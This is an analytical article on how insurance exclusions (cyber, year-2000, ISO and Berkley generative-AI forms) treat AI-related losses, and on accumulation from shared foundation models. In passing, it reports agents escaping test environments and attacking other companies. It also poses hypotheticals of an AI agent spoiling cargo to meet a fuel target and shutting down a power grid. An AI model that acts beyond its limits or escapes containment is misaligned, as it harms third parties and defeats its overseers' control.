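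Texas regulators resisted even this narrow exclusion. Most states approved a version for property policies, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Law Bulletin*, but Texas did not. Under the Texas Department of Insurance's *Year 2000 Coverage and Endorsements* (1998), insurers also could not attach the liability exclusions to every policy. For shops, hotels, churches and schools, an insurer had to justify the exclusion for a narrower class of business or for the individual customer. Property exclusions had to preserve cover for losses from causes the policy already insured, so a policy that covered fire would still cover a fire that followed a date error. The *Electronic Date Recognition Endorsement* similarly preserved cover for bodily injury and most physical damage. It mainly excluded the cost of repairing the computers and purely financial losses.

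An AI exclusion could also name a specific defect, as the year-2000 exclusions did. If it named a model copying itself onto outside servers, for example, an investigator could check the logs for that. But the year-2000 drafters had years of warning about one known fault. Nobody has a comparable list of faults for AI, and the exclusion would not apply to failures its drafter had not anticipated, such as a bad update that stops work at 50,000 firms.

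### A computer used to do harm

Marine insurers relied for many years on the International Underwriting Association's *Institute Cyber Attack Exclusion Clause* (2003), known as CL380. It excludes loss from the use of a computer, a program, a virus or any other electronic system "as a means for inflicting harm". The attacker need not be a state, so CL380 would exclude a criminal gang's attack on hospitals, which the newer cyber war clauses leave covered.

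The insurer has to prove harmful intent, which can be difficult even when the cause is clear. *Going dark*, a July 2026 briefing by the law firm HFW, considers a ship that runs aground after someone jams its satellite navigation. The insurer can establish the causal link fairly easily, because the clause's broad causal wording requires it to show only that the jamming put the ship in "special danger". But armed forces often jam signals to protect a port from drones, and thieves do it to steal cargo, without meaning to wreck the ship. A 2025 discussion paper from the Association of Average Adjusters suggested that courts might presume harmful intent in a known danger zone. HFW think English courts would be slow to do so, and doubt that the exclusion would apply without clear evidence.

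Read naturally, CL380 does not exclude an ordinary software failure, because such a failure has no harmful purpose. Insurance Marine News' *Marine cyber threat causing problems for t's & c's* (2018) reported that Lloyd's and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British insurers, wanted the clause to exclude non-malicious events as well. BMS's *London Market Cyber Exclusions* (2020), a broker's guide, says people were still debating whether the clause already excluded them.

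The Lloyd's Market Association's *Marine Cyber Endorsement* (2019) kept the old test and added a paragraph that preserves cover when nobody used the computer to inflict harm. BMS nevertheless told its clients that operational errors "remain excluded" under the endorsement, which is nearly the opposite of what the new paragraph provides.

Suppose an AI agent responsible for a ship's cargo systems shuts off the refrigeration to meet a fuel target. Under this wording, the insurer should pay, because no human wanted to spoil the cargo and the agent was trying to save fuel. If the agent had ruined the cargo deliberately, a court would have to decide whether a program can use a computer as a "means" of doing anything. The policyholder would probably have the stronger argument, because the insurer bears the burden of proof and unclear wording counts against it.

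### Any error at all

In January 2019 the Prudential Regulation Authority told insurers to manage silent cyber exposure better, and Lloyd's required its property insurers to state from January 2020 whether they covered cyber losses. The Lloyd's Market Association wrote two property clauses for this purpose, LMA 5400 and LMA 5401. Both exclude losses from a "cyber act" or a "cyber incident". *Insurers Take Steps to Reduce Silent Cyber Exposure* (Seaman, 2020) reprints much of their text.

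A cyber act is an "unauthorised, malicious or criminal act" involving any computer system. A cyber incident is "any error or omission" in using a computer system, or the system's partial or total failure. The system can belong to anyone, and the exclusion applies "regardless of any other cause" that contributed to the loss.

The stricter clause, the Lloyd's Market Association's *Property Cyber and Data Exclusion* (LMA 5401), excludes accidental cyber losses as well as those caused by attacks, so a claims handler does not have to identify an attacker or even establish that there was one. If a technician enters a wrong setting and wrecks a furnace, the insurer does not pay.

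A carve-back in LMA 5400 restores cover for a fire or explosion that results directly from a cyber incident, but not from a cyber act. The insurer pays if the technician's mistake makes the furnace explode, but not if a hacker changed the same setting. The London market's earlier property clauses, in use since 2001, had restored cover for fire and explosion even after a malicious virus. BMS warned that customers might now have no cover for the largest losses. It cited a German steel mill where hackers took over the control systems and the government reported "massive damage".

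The drafters deliberately excluded ordinary failures because they expected customers to insure them elsewhere. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Guidance Note LMA5668 and LMA5669* (2025) describes the same approach in terrorism insurance, where insurers should "exclude all cyber losses as a starting point" and then write separate cover. The same terms have spread to other kinds of policy. The association's *Cyber and Data Exclusion* (2025), for example, brings them into Canadian liability forms.

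Separate cyber cover is available, but it has gaps. Chubb's *Cyber Enterprise Risk Management Version 2.2* (2022), a policy from one of the largest cyber insurers, pays for income lost when human error or a programming error disrupts a computer system. Human error includes "an error in setting parameters". A faulty upgrade or patch counts only if the policyholder can show that the program had passed its tests before release. The policy would help with the factory's lost data and some of its lost income, but not with the furnace, because it excludes property damage.

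Data losses caused by physical damage can also fall outside both policies. If an ordinary fire destroys a company's servers, LMA 5401 excludes the lost data from the property policy, and Chubb's cyber policy excludes losses from fire. Brokers sell products to fill such gaps. BMS describes one that covers property damage the property insurer won't pay for, though the customer may have to wait for that insurer to refuse the claim first. The nuclear pools match their exclusions more closely because insurers designed the two together.

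### Whether "computer system" already includes AI

In March 2026 the International Underwriting Association observed that the London market's existing definition of a computer system may already include AI. The wording of LMA 5401 supports this, since it defines a computer system as any computer, hardware, software, server or cloud, among other things, and an AI model is software running on a server. Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) defines the term in almost the same words. If an AI controller's error ruins a furnace, a property insurer using LMA 5401 can refuse the claim without mentioning AI.

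A separate AI exclusion would add little to that policy and might make the insurer's position worse. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a lawyer's presentation to London insurers, gives a typical definition of AI as any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". To use an exclusion with this definition, the insurer would have to show that the furnace controller inferred its settings rather than followed fixed rules, which LMA 5401 does not require. As with the lead and asbestos exclusions in Alaska, the policyholder could also argue that the cyber exclusion does not cover AI, because the insurer added a separate exclusion for it.

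An AI exclusion would add more where no computer has failed. Suppose an AI design tool recommends a cheaper adhesive, an engineer approves it and a floor later comes apart. The tool worked as its maker intended, so a policyholder could argue that there was no error in using a computer. An AI exclusion would avoid that argument, but so would the International Underwriting Association's absolute cyber clause, which Seaman also reprints. That clause requires only the "use or operation" of a computer system.

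Hopkins included a specimen absolute exclusion for liability claims that goes further. It would exclude claims that a company failed to notice that someone else's message was AI-generated, trained its staff badly in using AI, or misled investors about its AI plans. These claims concern people's conduct around the technology, and most are the sort that liability insurers handle every year. The extra wording therefore removes a lot of cover without doing much about catastrophes.

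An AI exclusion would make the largest difference in a cyber policy, where the definition of a computer system grants cover instead of removing it. Chubb's policy never mentions AI, but its definition includes software, and it covers computing services that a provider runs under contract, so a rented foundation model would probably qualify. This is the most dangerous kind of silent AI because one faulty model could produce thousands of valid claims. But if the insurer added an AI exclusion, a customer who bought cyber cover because their property policy excluded software would have no cover for AI failures under either policy.

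### Counting the victims

Cyber insurers face accumulation directly, and some have written it into their policies. Chubb (2021) warned that a single attack on a widely used platform, or a single failure of one, could exceed the whole industry's capacity. It now divides cyber losses into limited-impact events and "widespread events", and customers can buy a separate limit for each. Widespread events include attacks through trusted software and attacks on severe vulnerabilities, whether known only to criminals or already known but unpatched. They also include a residual group, such as a 2020 cloud outage in Virginia. A later Chubb claims report confirms that such events can begin with a software malfunction or human error.

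An ordinary failure at one firm therefore keeps its normal cover, while a failure that spreads through a shared platform may have a lower limit. Investigators need time to work out which kind of event it was, so Chubb does not count the money it spends on the emergency response before then against the widespread-event limit.

Houston Casualty Company's *Widespread Event Exclusion* (2026) removes cover entirely when related hacking attacks affect 150 other customers with the same insurance within ninety days. Attacks are related if they share an attacker, a method, a vulnerability or an affected vendor. The insurer can rely on government statements, news reports, experts and its own claims records. The exclusion never applies to scams that trick an employee into helping or to accidental outages, however many firms the outage affects.

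This clause comes closer than any earlier one to measuring what makes an event hard to insure, and a claims handler can apply it by counting the other claims on the company's books. But policyholders can't check that count, and a dentist hacked on the first day may not learn for three months whether the exclusion applies. The number is also crude, because an insurer with 100,000 cyber customers could easily pay 150 claims of ordinary size, while one with 300 customers would be paying claims to half of them.

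Other clauses list shared services that are too widely used to insure. Chubb's policy excludes any failure of "infrastructure" that a third party runs. This means utilities, satellites, payment platforms and the basic systems of the internet, including internet service providers, but AI model providers are not on the list. The claims handler has to show only that the failed service is on the list and that the loss arose from the failure. Intent and the number of victims don't matter, so the exclusion also applies when a builder cuts one shop's broadband cable.

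The table shows how four of these clauses apply to the same events, assuming that the policy would otherwise cover the loss and that the insurer can prove the facts.

| Event | CL380 | LMA 5401 | Houston Casualty | Chubb's infrastructure exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A technician's wrong setting stops one factory | Covered | Excluded | Covered | Covered |
| A builder cuts one shop's broadband cable | Covered | Excluded | Covered | Excluded |
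| A gang wipes one firm's files | Excluded | Excluded | Covered | Covered |
| A gang uses one vendor's software to wipe files at 400 of the insurer's customers | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Covered |
| A faulty AI model update stops work at 50,000 firms | Covered | Excluded | Covered | Covered |
| An AI agent's mistake shuts down the power grid for a week | Covered | Excluded | Covered | Excluded |

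Only LMA 5401 excludes the faulty model update, but it also excludes the technician's mistake. An insurer could fix this by deleting the word "hacking" from the Houston Casualty clause, so that any failure with a common source counted toward the threshold of 150.

### Declaring a catastrophe by its size

An insurer can count losses only among its own customers, but the Cyber Monitoring Centre has assessed them across the UK since February 2025. The Centre is an independent nonprofit that the insurance industry helped to set up. Its expert committee grades major cyber events from one to five according to the UK financial loss and the number of organizations affected. The committee considers an event only if the losses could exceed £100 million.

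In its first grading, in June 2025, the Centre put that April's attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op in category two, with an estimated cost of £270 million to £440 million. In October it put the attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in category three. That attack stopped production for weeks, cost about £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organizations, many of them suppliers and dealers.

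The committee assigned these grades without having to decide what kind of software had failed or whether it contained AI. A policy could refer to the grades, as American terrorism policies refer to the Treasury's certification, without needing a technical definition. The committee also issued them quickly, about two months after the retail attacks and seven weeks after the attack on Jaguar Land Rover, and no minister had to weigh the cost to the government.

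Before adding up losses, the Centre has to decide which ones belong to the same event. It treated the two retail attacks as one event partly because the same group claimed both and the methods were similar. A policyholder who would lose cover because of a higher grade would have a reason to dispute this attribution evidence. If thousands of firms had trouble with AI systems in the same week, the committee would have to find out whether the systems shared a model before it could grade the losses as one event.

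A national total is also a rough guide to what insurers can bear. It includes uninsured losses, and it can be large because one company lost a great deal. An insurer with no customers in the car industry might have paid nothing for the Jaguar Land Rover attack. But if a small parts supplier's policy excluded category three events, the supplier would have lost cover for a modest claim because of the carmaker's losses.

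### Whether the technology should matter

All of these clauses except the Centre's grades and, to some extent, the widespread-event terms depend first on what technology was involved. The insurance law scholars Knutsen and Stempel argue in *The Techno-Neutrality Solution to Navigating Insurance Coverage for Cyber Losses* (2018) that this is a mistake. They say insurers have cut electronic losses out of traditional policies and driven customers to cyber policies that have no standard wording and are full of gaps. They would prefer insurers to "simply fold cyber-loss coverage into traditional coverage products", so that coverage would depend on the kind of loss, whatever technology was involved.

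On this view, the wrecked furnace is property damage and belongs in the property policy, whether a technician, a hacker or an AI controller chose the setting. The factory would deal with one insurer, and no expert would have to testify about whether the controller's program "infers" anything. Knutsen and Stempel consider this approach better for the market than untested new products or arbitrary gaps in old ones.

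Some insurers describe AI in similar terms. Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, an April 2026 guide for business customers, calls it "a multiplier of existing insured perils". A payroll fraud that uses a cloned voice is still a crime loss, and a chatbot's leak of customers' details is still a privacy breach. But the guide warns that AI can repeat one error across thousands of transactions and make losses more correlated.

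Insurers' main reply to techno-neutrality is that software can cause many losses at once. An insurer that classifies a loss as a fire still doesn't know how many fires will start on the same day. Furnaces in a thousand factories normally fail one at a time, but one bad update to a shared controller could damage them all in an afternoon. The NotPetya malware had already caused losses across many policies, a problem that the Carnegie Endowment (2020) calls aggregation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80% of frontier AI deployments depend on three model providers. It also warns that if insurers suddenly withdrew after a disaster with $100 billion of direct damage, the wider economic loss could reach several trillion dollars.

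This reply is a good answer to the proposal to put every software loss back into ordinary policies at the old price, but it is a weaker argument for an AI exclusion. A cloud outage or a bad security update, such as CrowdStrike's in 2024, can spread losses in the same way without any AI model failing, and a chatbot that gives one customer bad advice causes a loss that does not spread. The reply supports an exclusion based on how many policyholders a single failure affects, which need not mention AI.

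But counting policyholders would not be enough on its own. If a terrorist used a model's instructions to kill thousands of people, the victims' families might all sue one developer. The developer's liability insurer would face an enormous loss from a single policyholder, and the count under a clause like Houston Casualty's would not reach 150.

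## AI exclusions that insurers have already filed

American insurers can already add an AI exclusion to most liability policies that businesses buy. They usually have to file the wording with state regulators first, which makes it public. The most influential exclusions come from the insurer W. R. Berkley and from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), whose older forms exclude nuclear material and viruses.

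### Three short forms

According to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026), ISO published six forms on generative AI in July 2025. They come in three versions, which insurers could use from January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, is for ordinary general liability policies. It removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes libel. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 is for policies that cover harm from goods a business has sold or work it has finished.

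The Insurance Services Office's one-page form CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI. It defines generative AI as "a machine-based learning system or model" that learns from data and has "the ability to create content or responses", such as text, images, audio, video and code. The office's form CG 40 48 uses the same definition. Neither form has a carve-back, an exception that restores some of the excluded coverage.

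The definition seems to be new. Verisk, ISO's parent company, based it on definitions from government sources and the state insurance commissioners' association, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a guide from the Big "I", the independent insurance agents' trade association. But Gale, in *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions*, could not find a close match for it.

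Under this definition, a system counts as generative AI based on what it can do, regardless of how the policyholder uses it. A large language model that a company uses only to sort its mail into two folders would still qualify, because it is capable of generating new text.

The injury must also arise out of the system itself, and the form doesn't mention the system's use or output. A policyholder could therefore argue that an employee's careless reliance on a chatbot, rather than the chatbot itself, caused an injury. That argument would probably fail in New York, where the court in *Maroney* rejected a similar argument about premises.

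### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

Berkley wrote its exclusion for policies that cover lawsuits against a company's directors, professional mistakes, and mistakes in running employee benefit plans. *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, by lawyers at Hunton in the National Law Review, reprints the full text. The exclusion removes cover for claims arising out of "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", whoever the user or developer is. It therefore applies even when the only person using AI is a criminal who clones a voice to persuade a bookkeeper to pay out a client's money.

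The word "alleged" may matter as much as the definition. CSIS points out that a plaintiff need only assert that AI was involved, however weakly, for the insurer to invoke the exclusion. Insurers often decide whether to pay for a company's defense by reading the complaint, so one loose sentence about an algorithm could leave the company to pay for its own lawyers. Plaintiffs usually want the defendant to have insurance, so their lawyers have a reason to leave AI out of the complaint.

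Berkley's text also lists examples, including any product or service "incorporating Artificial Intelligence". Suppose a firm sells tax software with a built-in chatbot, and a customer sues because an employee typed last year's tax rates into the program. The insurer could argue that the claim arises out of a product that incorporates AI, even though the chatbot did not cause the error. The firm could reply that the endorsement lists such products only as an example of the "use" of AI, so the exclusion applies only if the AI contributed to the loss.

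Berkley had introduced this exclusion by May 2025, when Hunton's lawyers published the full endorsement, and had filed it with regulators by October, when Gale described the filing. CSIS credits the Financial Times with first reporting the filing, but that story appeared in November. The wording has since reached London, where the specimen exclusion that Hopkins showed to insurers in April 2026 follows it almost word for word.

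Berkley's definition of AI has two parts. The first covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It is close to a definition that the OECD, a group of 38 countries, agreed in 2023 for use in laws and regulations. The second part adds systems that imitate their input data to produce synthetic content. Gale notes that this part is similar to a 2023 White House executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

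A broad definition of AI does less harm in a law than in an exclusion. The EU's AI Act defines AI in nearly the same words as the OECD, but uses the definition only to decide which systems the law might apply to. Most of the act's duties depend on what a system is for, so almost none apply to a spam filter. According to the act's introduction, the definition leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. Berkley's exclusion lacks that clarification and applies whatever a system is for, so the insurer can refuse any claim that arises from the use of a system that meets the definition.

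### Other insurers' definitions

Some insurers struggled to define the technology they wanted to exclude in the early filings that Gale compared in October 2025. Cincinnati Financial's definition opens with "any technology that allows machines to mimic human thinking or learning", which might include a 1980s chess program. It then borrows the OECD's wording and ends with "in order to generate derived synthetic content". If that final phrase limits everything before it, the exclusion applies only to generative AI, even though the defined term is "artificial intelligence". A program that ranks job applicants fits the opening words but not the closing ones, so a court that reads unclear wording against the drafter would probably not apply the exclusion to it.

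Frederick Mutual defined AI as "anything that uses artificial intelligence". This definition is circular, so a judge would have little choice but to look elsewhere for a meaning. When a policy leaves a term undefined, courts normally turn to a dictionary or common usage, according to Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026).

Philadelphia Insurance filed, and later withdrew, a definition of generative AI that covered the content an AI tool produces, such as a false paragraph written by a chatbot, but not the tool itself. Under this definition, if a robot arm hit a worker, the policyholder could argue that no generative AI was involved, whatever software controlled the arm.

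### The definitions applied to everyday tools

The table applies the ISO and Berkley definitions of AI to six common tools and gives the wording relevant to each result. It shows only whether each tool counts as AI. To apply the exclusion, the insurer must also connect the tool to the loss.

| Tool | ISO: generative AI? | Berkley: AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Regression model that predicts a number from past figures | Arguable ("responses") | Probably ("predictions") |
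| Older spam filter that learned from examples | Doubtful (it creates no "content") | Yes ("decisions") |
| Spam filter built on a large language model | Yes ("ability to create content") | Yes ("decisions") |
| Code assistant that wrote one line of a program | Yes ("code") | Yes ("content") |
| Chatbot that helped to design a ladder | Yes ("text") | Yes ("recommendations") |
| Thermostat that follows fixed rules | No (it learned nothing from data) | Probably not (it "infers" nothing) |

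Businesses were using regression models, which are formulas that a computer fits to past figures, long before anyone sold AI. Suppose an engineer uses one to predict how much snow a carport will have to bear, and the carport collapses. To exclude the claim under ISO's definition, the insurer would have to call the predicted number a "response". ISO's drafters surely meant a reply to a user, although statisticians also use the word for the quantity a regression predicts.

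Berkley's definition mentions predictions, and Gale thinks even a statistical model might meet it. The engineer's best answer is that the computer inferred the formula once, when it fitted the past figures, and has only multiplied and added since.

If either spam filter hides a tenant's warning about a loose railing and somebody falls, the landlord faces the same lawsuit. But under CG 40 47, the landlord's cover could depend on which kind of filter the email provider had installed, which few landlords would know.

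The code assistant clearly counts as generative AI, so any dispute would be about its connection to the loss. Suppose a programmer used it to write one of the ten thousand lines in an elevator's control software, and the elevator drops and injures someone. If the fault was in the assistant's line, the injury arises out of generative AI on the broad reading of "arising out of", even if a human reviewed the line. If the fault was in another line, the elevator would have dropped anyway, and New York's "but for" test would favor the policyholder. The insurer has to prove which line failed and whether the assistant wrote it, which may be hard if the company kept no record of which lines came from the assistant.

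If a chatbot recommended the thin ladder rungs that snapped, a Texas court could easily find that the injury arose out of generative AI, even though the ladder contains no software and an engineer approved the drawing. South Carolina's highest court rejects the broad reading of "arising out of" in exclusions, so the manufacturer could argue there that the engineer's approval was the real cause.

Small uses of this kind are common. Rosanes cites a survey of more than 1,000 leaders in commercial contracting, in which 38% reported that AI had a measurable effect on their business, up from 17% a year earlier. They used it most often to estimate costs. Matt Levin of the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage warned that the exclusion could apply to a claim if a contractor had used AI for a single estimate or design decision that contributed to it. An AI estimate that got the amount of steel wrong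 might contribute to a wall collapsing, but one that got the price wrong rarely would.

### Filing, approval and use

Insurers took up the forms quickly. Trades Coverage searched state filings up to July 31, 2026 and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia, compared with none in mid-2025. Of those, 2,369 were in force. By April the filers included AIG, Berkley, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). The 4,078 records are filings in individual states, not policies, so they don't establish that thousands of policies carry the exclusion, as the article's title states.

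An insurer that files a form may never use it. Big "I" describes filing as a way to keep a "back-pocket tool" for risky customers or future disputes. According to CSIS, AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026).

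Insurers still seem likely to use the exclusions widely. Jones Day (2026) noted that the industry relies heavily on ISO's forms, and PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* gives an estimate that they underlie about 82% of American property and casualty policies. The co-founder of Testudo predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the exclusions at once, though he had a commercial reason to hope so because his startup sells separate AI cover.

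Regulators have rarely objected to AI exclusions. The news site The Information reported in April 2026 that they had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI-related losses. PYMNTS adds that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. Insuraviews, which analyzes filings, put the approval rate for the first months of 2026 at just over 41% and the disapproval rate below 1%. The approval rates probably differ because Insuraviews looked at a wider group of insurers and because many of the filings it counted were still awaiting a decision.

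A high approval rate is weak evidence that regulators think the wording is good, because in some states an insurer can treat a form as approved if the regulator does not reject it within a set time. Insuraviews found that regulators' reasons for refusing AI exclusions included overly broad language, a missing or inadequate definition of generative AI, terms that freed the insurer from defending lawsuits, and conflicts with new state laws on AI.

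### The dispute over breadth

Verisk limited the exclusion to generative AI to keep it from being too broad. Lam told Gale that businesses have used AI for decades, and that several insurers had said generative AI presents "unique risks". This limit is reasonable, because insurers have been paying for the mistakes of older statistical tools for years without much trouble. But the exclusion also leaves out some prominent AI risks. Gale mentions discrimination by biased hiring or lending software, which need not be generative.

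Lam has also defended exclusions in general, saying that insurers need to know what they are taking on in return for a premium and that without exclusions, underwriters "might just walk away from the risk". The reinsurance broker Lockton Re gave this argument some support in February 2026. It found that general liability insurers do not model or price AI risks, so the gap between what they intend to cover and what they actually cover is probably growing. An express exclusion ends this unintended, or "silent", AI cover, and a business that knows it is not covered can look for cover elsewhere.

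Separate insurance for the excluded AI risks is not yet a large market. Rosanes reports that no state-approved product replaces the coverage the exclusions remove, whereas separate cyber policies were already on sale when ISO dealt with cyber risk in general liability forms. Specialist insurers do offer AI liability policies, with limits of $2 million to $50 million, according to PYMNTS. Testudo planned to cover injury and property damage from AI outputs, but not for the companies that develop the models. No arrangement comparable to the nuclear insurance pools covers the risks that the AI exclusions remove.

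Insurers can also end silent cover by expressly covering AI. Some British insurers are doing this while American ones concentrate on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. For example, CSIS reports that CFC, a specialist insurer, wrote AI cover into seven of its product lines in June 2026. Insurers that want clear wording therefore have a reason to mention AI in their policies, but not necessarily to exclude it.

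The insurance broker Marsh has made the most prominent case against broad exclusions. On an earnings call in October 2026, its chief executive John Doyle warned of confusion and noted "very limited claim activity to date". On the same call, Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, said that where AI is just a new form of an existing risk, it will be "impossible to unbundle it from the causal pathways" that lead to a loss. Marsh has an interest in keeping policies broad because it makes money by arranging cover. But Studer's point fits the ladder and the elevator, where the AI's contribution is mixed with ordinary human decisions. Saini reports that Studer was open to the possibility of a further category of risk unique to AI, though Marsh was not certain that one exists.

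Policyholders' lawyers at Hunton criticize the definitions, arguing that the brokers, risk managers, claims handlers and judges who deal with policies cannot say what happens inside an AI system. This is a little overstated, since judges decide patent and medical cases with the help of expert witnesses. The objection is stronger for small claims, where hiring an expert on whether a spam filter "infers" anything could cost more than the loss.

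*The End of 'Silent AI'?*, by the law firm Fenwick, points out that coverage usually depends on the legal nature of a claim, so a discrimination lawsuit belongs under employment practices cover whether a manager or a program rejected the applicant. AI exclusions depend instead on the technology involved. If each of a company's policies has its own AI exclusion, with its own definition, one event could end up covered by none of them. PYMNTS also reports the concern that some policyholders' cover could become illusory, an objection that Indiana's highest court accepted against the pollution exclusion.

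No court is known to have ruled on the meaning of any of these exclusions as of early December 2026. In July, Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer at Lathrop GPM, told Insurance Journal that there was not yet a leading case on how courts would interpret them. Lyons, writing in December, still describes the disputes over "arising out of" as yet to come. McMullin expects the first cases to involve directors' cover and professional liability, because many AI lawsuits so far concern what companies told their shareholders. Competition may limit the exclusions' effect before then. McMullin said that insurers have reason to hesitate, since an aggressive exclusion makes a policy harder to sell.

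### No size and no event

Insurers wrote these forms in response to lawsuits. Insurance Journal cites a study by the broker Gallagher that found AI-related lawsuits rose 978% from 2021 to 2025, presumably from a small base. Patent claims made up 11.9% of the cases, copyright claims 11.2%, and claims over privacy and similar harms 10.2%. An insurer worried about a stream of such claims wants to be able to exclude AI altogether. It doesn't need to specify which failures would be catastrophic, and none of the filed wordings includes such a definition.

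Each exclusion consists of a definition of AI and a phrase that links AI to the loss. None sets a minimum number of deaths or sum of money, or requires that the same failure has harmed other policyholders. Berkley's list comes closest to naming a feared event, because it includes the breach of a duty concerning the "containment" of AI. According to Saini, OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and attacked other companies without being instructed to. A lawsuit over such an attack might fall under "containment", but that is one example on a list that also includes promises made by a chatbot.

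In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. CSIS puts the cost at 812 Canadian dollars and compares it with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement to show how widely AI losses vary. An insurer using Berkley's wording could refuse to cover either loss.

An insurer could avoid defining a catastrophe by excluding every claim that involves AI, and for some events this would work. If terrorists used a model's instructions to kill thousands of people, CG 40 47 would very likely spare the developer's general liability insurer from paying the families. But the same form could also exclude claims that almost any liability insurer could afford. Rosanes describes how it could apply to a single injured worker if an employer had used AI to investigate an earlier accident and the output contributed to the injury.

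The ISO forms are broad, but they could still fail to exclude a catastrophe. A system that has learned to balance a power grid might output only switch settings. If it shut down the grid for a week and people died in the cold, the utility would have a fair argument that the system created neither content nor responses, so its policy still covered the deaths.

The forms would also do little about a faulty model update that stopped work at 50,000 firms. Most of those firms would lose income without any injury or property damage, and a general liability policy doesn't cover a firm's own lost income, whether or not it excludes AI. The claims would go to cyber insurers, many of which, according to Fenwick, still treat AI as an extension of the perils they already cover. PYMNTS reports that some insurers are moving to cap AI losses in cyber policies, but losses could still accumulate across many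 capped policies.

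## Excluding the failure of a shared AI model

An insurer that fears accumulation could exclude only the losses that start in a foundation model and still cover the mistakes its customers make in using one. Trout and colleagues call this the most workable approach today. They would exclude losses from hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), outages and systemic defects in a model that the policyholder rents from its developer. This exclusion comes closer to a catastrophe exclusion than any of the filed AI exclusions, because it targets failures that many customers could suffer together. It resembles the infrastructure exclusions in cyber policies, with a model provider in place of a power company.

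This example uses invented numbers to apply the earlier comparison of independent and shared losses to AI models. An insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a year. The table compares three possible sources of that 1%. The last column gives the number of claims the insurer must be able to pay to stay solvent in 199 years out of 200.

| Source of the 1% risk | Average claims a year | Typical year | Claims it must be able to pay |
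|---|---|---|---|
| Each customer's own mistakes | 10 | About 10 | 19 |
| One model that all 1,000 customers share | 10 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Three models, each with a third of the customers | 10 | 0 | About 333 |

An insurer whose customers all share one model needs more than fifty times as much money available as one whose customers fail separately. Spreading the customers over three models that fail independently cuts that sum by two-thirds but makes at least one shared failure about three times as likely in any year. The exclusion would remove shared failures from the policy, so the insurer would need only enough money to cover separate ones.

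Actual concentration lies somewhere between the second and third rows. By Trout and colleagues' count, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are behind more than 80% of deployments. That figure overstates the chance of everyone failing at once, because each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and most application developers keep a backup with another provider. A backup helps in an outage, but it does little when a model keeps running and gives wrong answers, because nobody knows to switch.

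Insurers also can't easily measure their own exposure. Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks how many AI agents depend on the same few providers. Hinton (2026) reports in *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* that, according to the analytics firm CyberCube, an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude but not what for. The use matters because a bakery that writes menus with a model would lose much less from a bad update than a clinic that sorts patients with it.

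### One new problem among 55 threats

Leung and colleagues reached a similar view of concentration by comparing 55 threats with 26 insurance items. Most of the threats came from catalogs that security researchers maintain, and the insurance items were 14 AI products, six older types of policy and six exclusions. Three people independently coded every pairing as covered, silent, excluded or without a visible position. They discussed disagreements and took the more cautious code if they could not agree. AI models helped them find sources and check consistency, but did not choose the codes. A single press report was not enough for them to mark a threat as covered or excluded.

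The study found no product that covers the losses that accumulate across many insurers' customers when a shared model fails. It identifies these accumulating losses as the only new insurability problem in the catalog. The other difficult cases had familiar answers. Lying to investors about a company's AI is an old kind of misconduct, and a company whose agent can be tricked into leaking data should redesign the agent before looking for insurance.

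This conclusion comes from applying the six tests of insurability to the concentration row, not from counting the pairings. Concentration is one row out of 55, and most pairings had no visible position. The losses are not independent, the largest possible loss has no clear limit, and few customers would pay a premium high enough to cover the worst year's losses. Leung and colleagues contrast the failure of a shared model with a hurricane, which comes from outside the insured businesses and has a measurable strength. A faulty model has no comparable scale of severity.

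"New" may be a little strong, since cyber insurers have modeled cloud outages for years. The study relied partly on marketing pages and had no data on the frequency or cost of claims. Its argument about concentration also relies on remarks by Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who contributed to the paper by Trout and colleagues, so the two papers are not fully independent evidence. Leung and colleagues say they would be proved wrong if a serious provider failure caused widespread losses without much disruption to insurers. They expect some insurers to adopt exclusions for provider failures within a year or two.

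### Whose mistake it was

Trout and colleagues acknowledge the main difficulty with their proposal. The exclusion is "straightforward enough to draft", but telling a model's hallucination from a customer's configuration error is "often impossible without proper technical logs and controls". Without those, they say, the exclusion only moves the uncertainty from the policy into the claims process.

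Suppose a food wholesaler uses an AI agent to reorder stock, and it buys 40,000 eggs instead of 4,000. The wholesaler claims for the eggs it has to throw away. The exclusion applies if the model misread a number, but the insurer pays if the wholesaler set the agent up badly. The table lists the evidence an investigator would want.

| Evidence | Question it could answer | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
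| Model version | Did the provider change the model just before the order? | The provider, and perhaps the wholesaler |
| Prompts | Did the instructions ask for a month's eggs instead of a week's? | The wholesaler or its software vendor |
| Retrieved data | Did the agent read an old stock list? | The wholesaler |
| Tool calls | Did the ordering software mistake cartons for single eggs? | The wholesaler, the vendor and often the provider |
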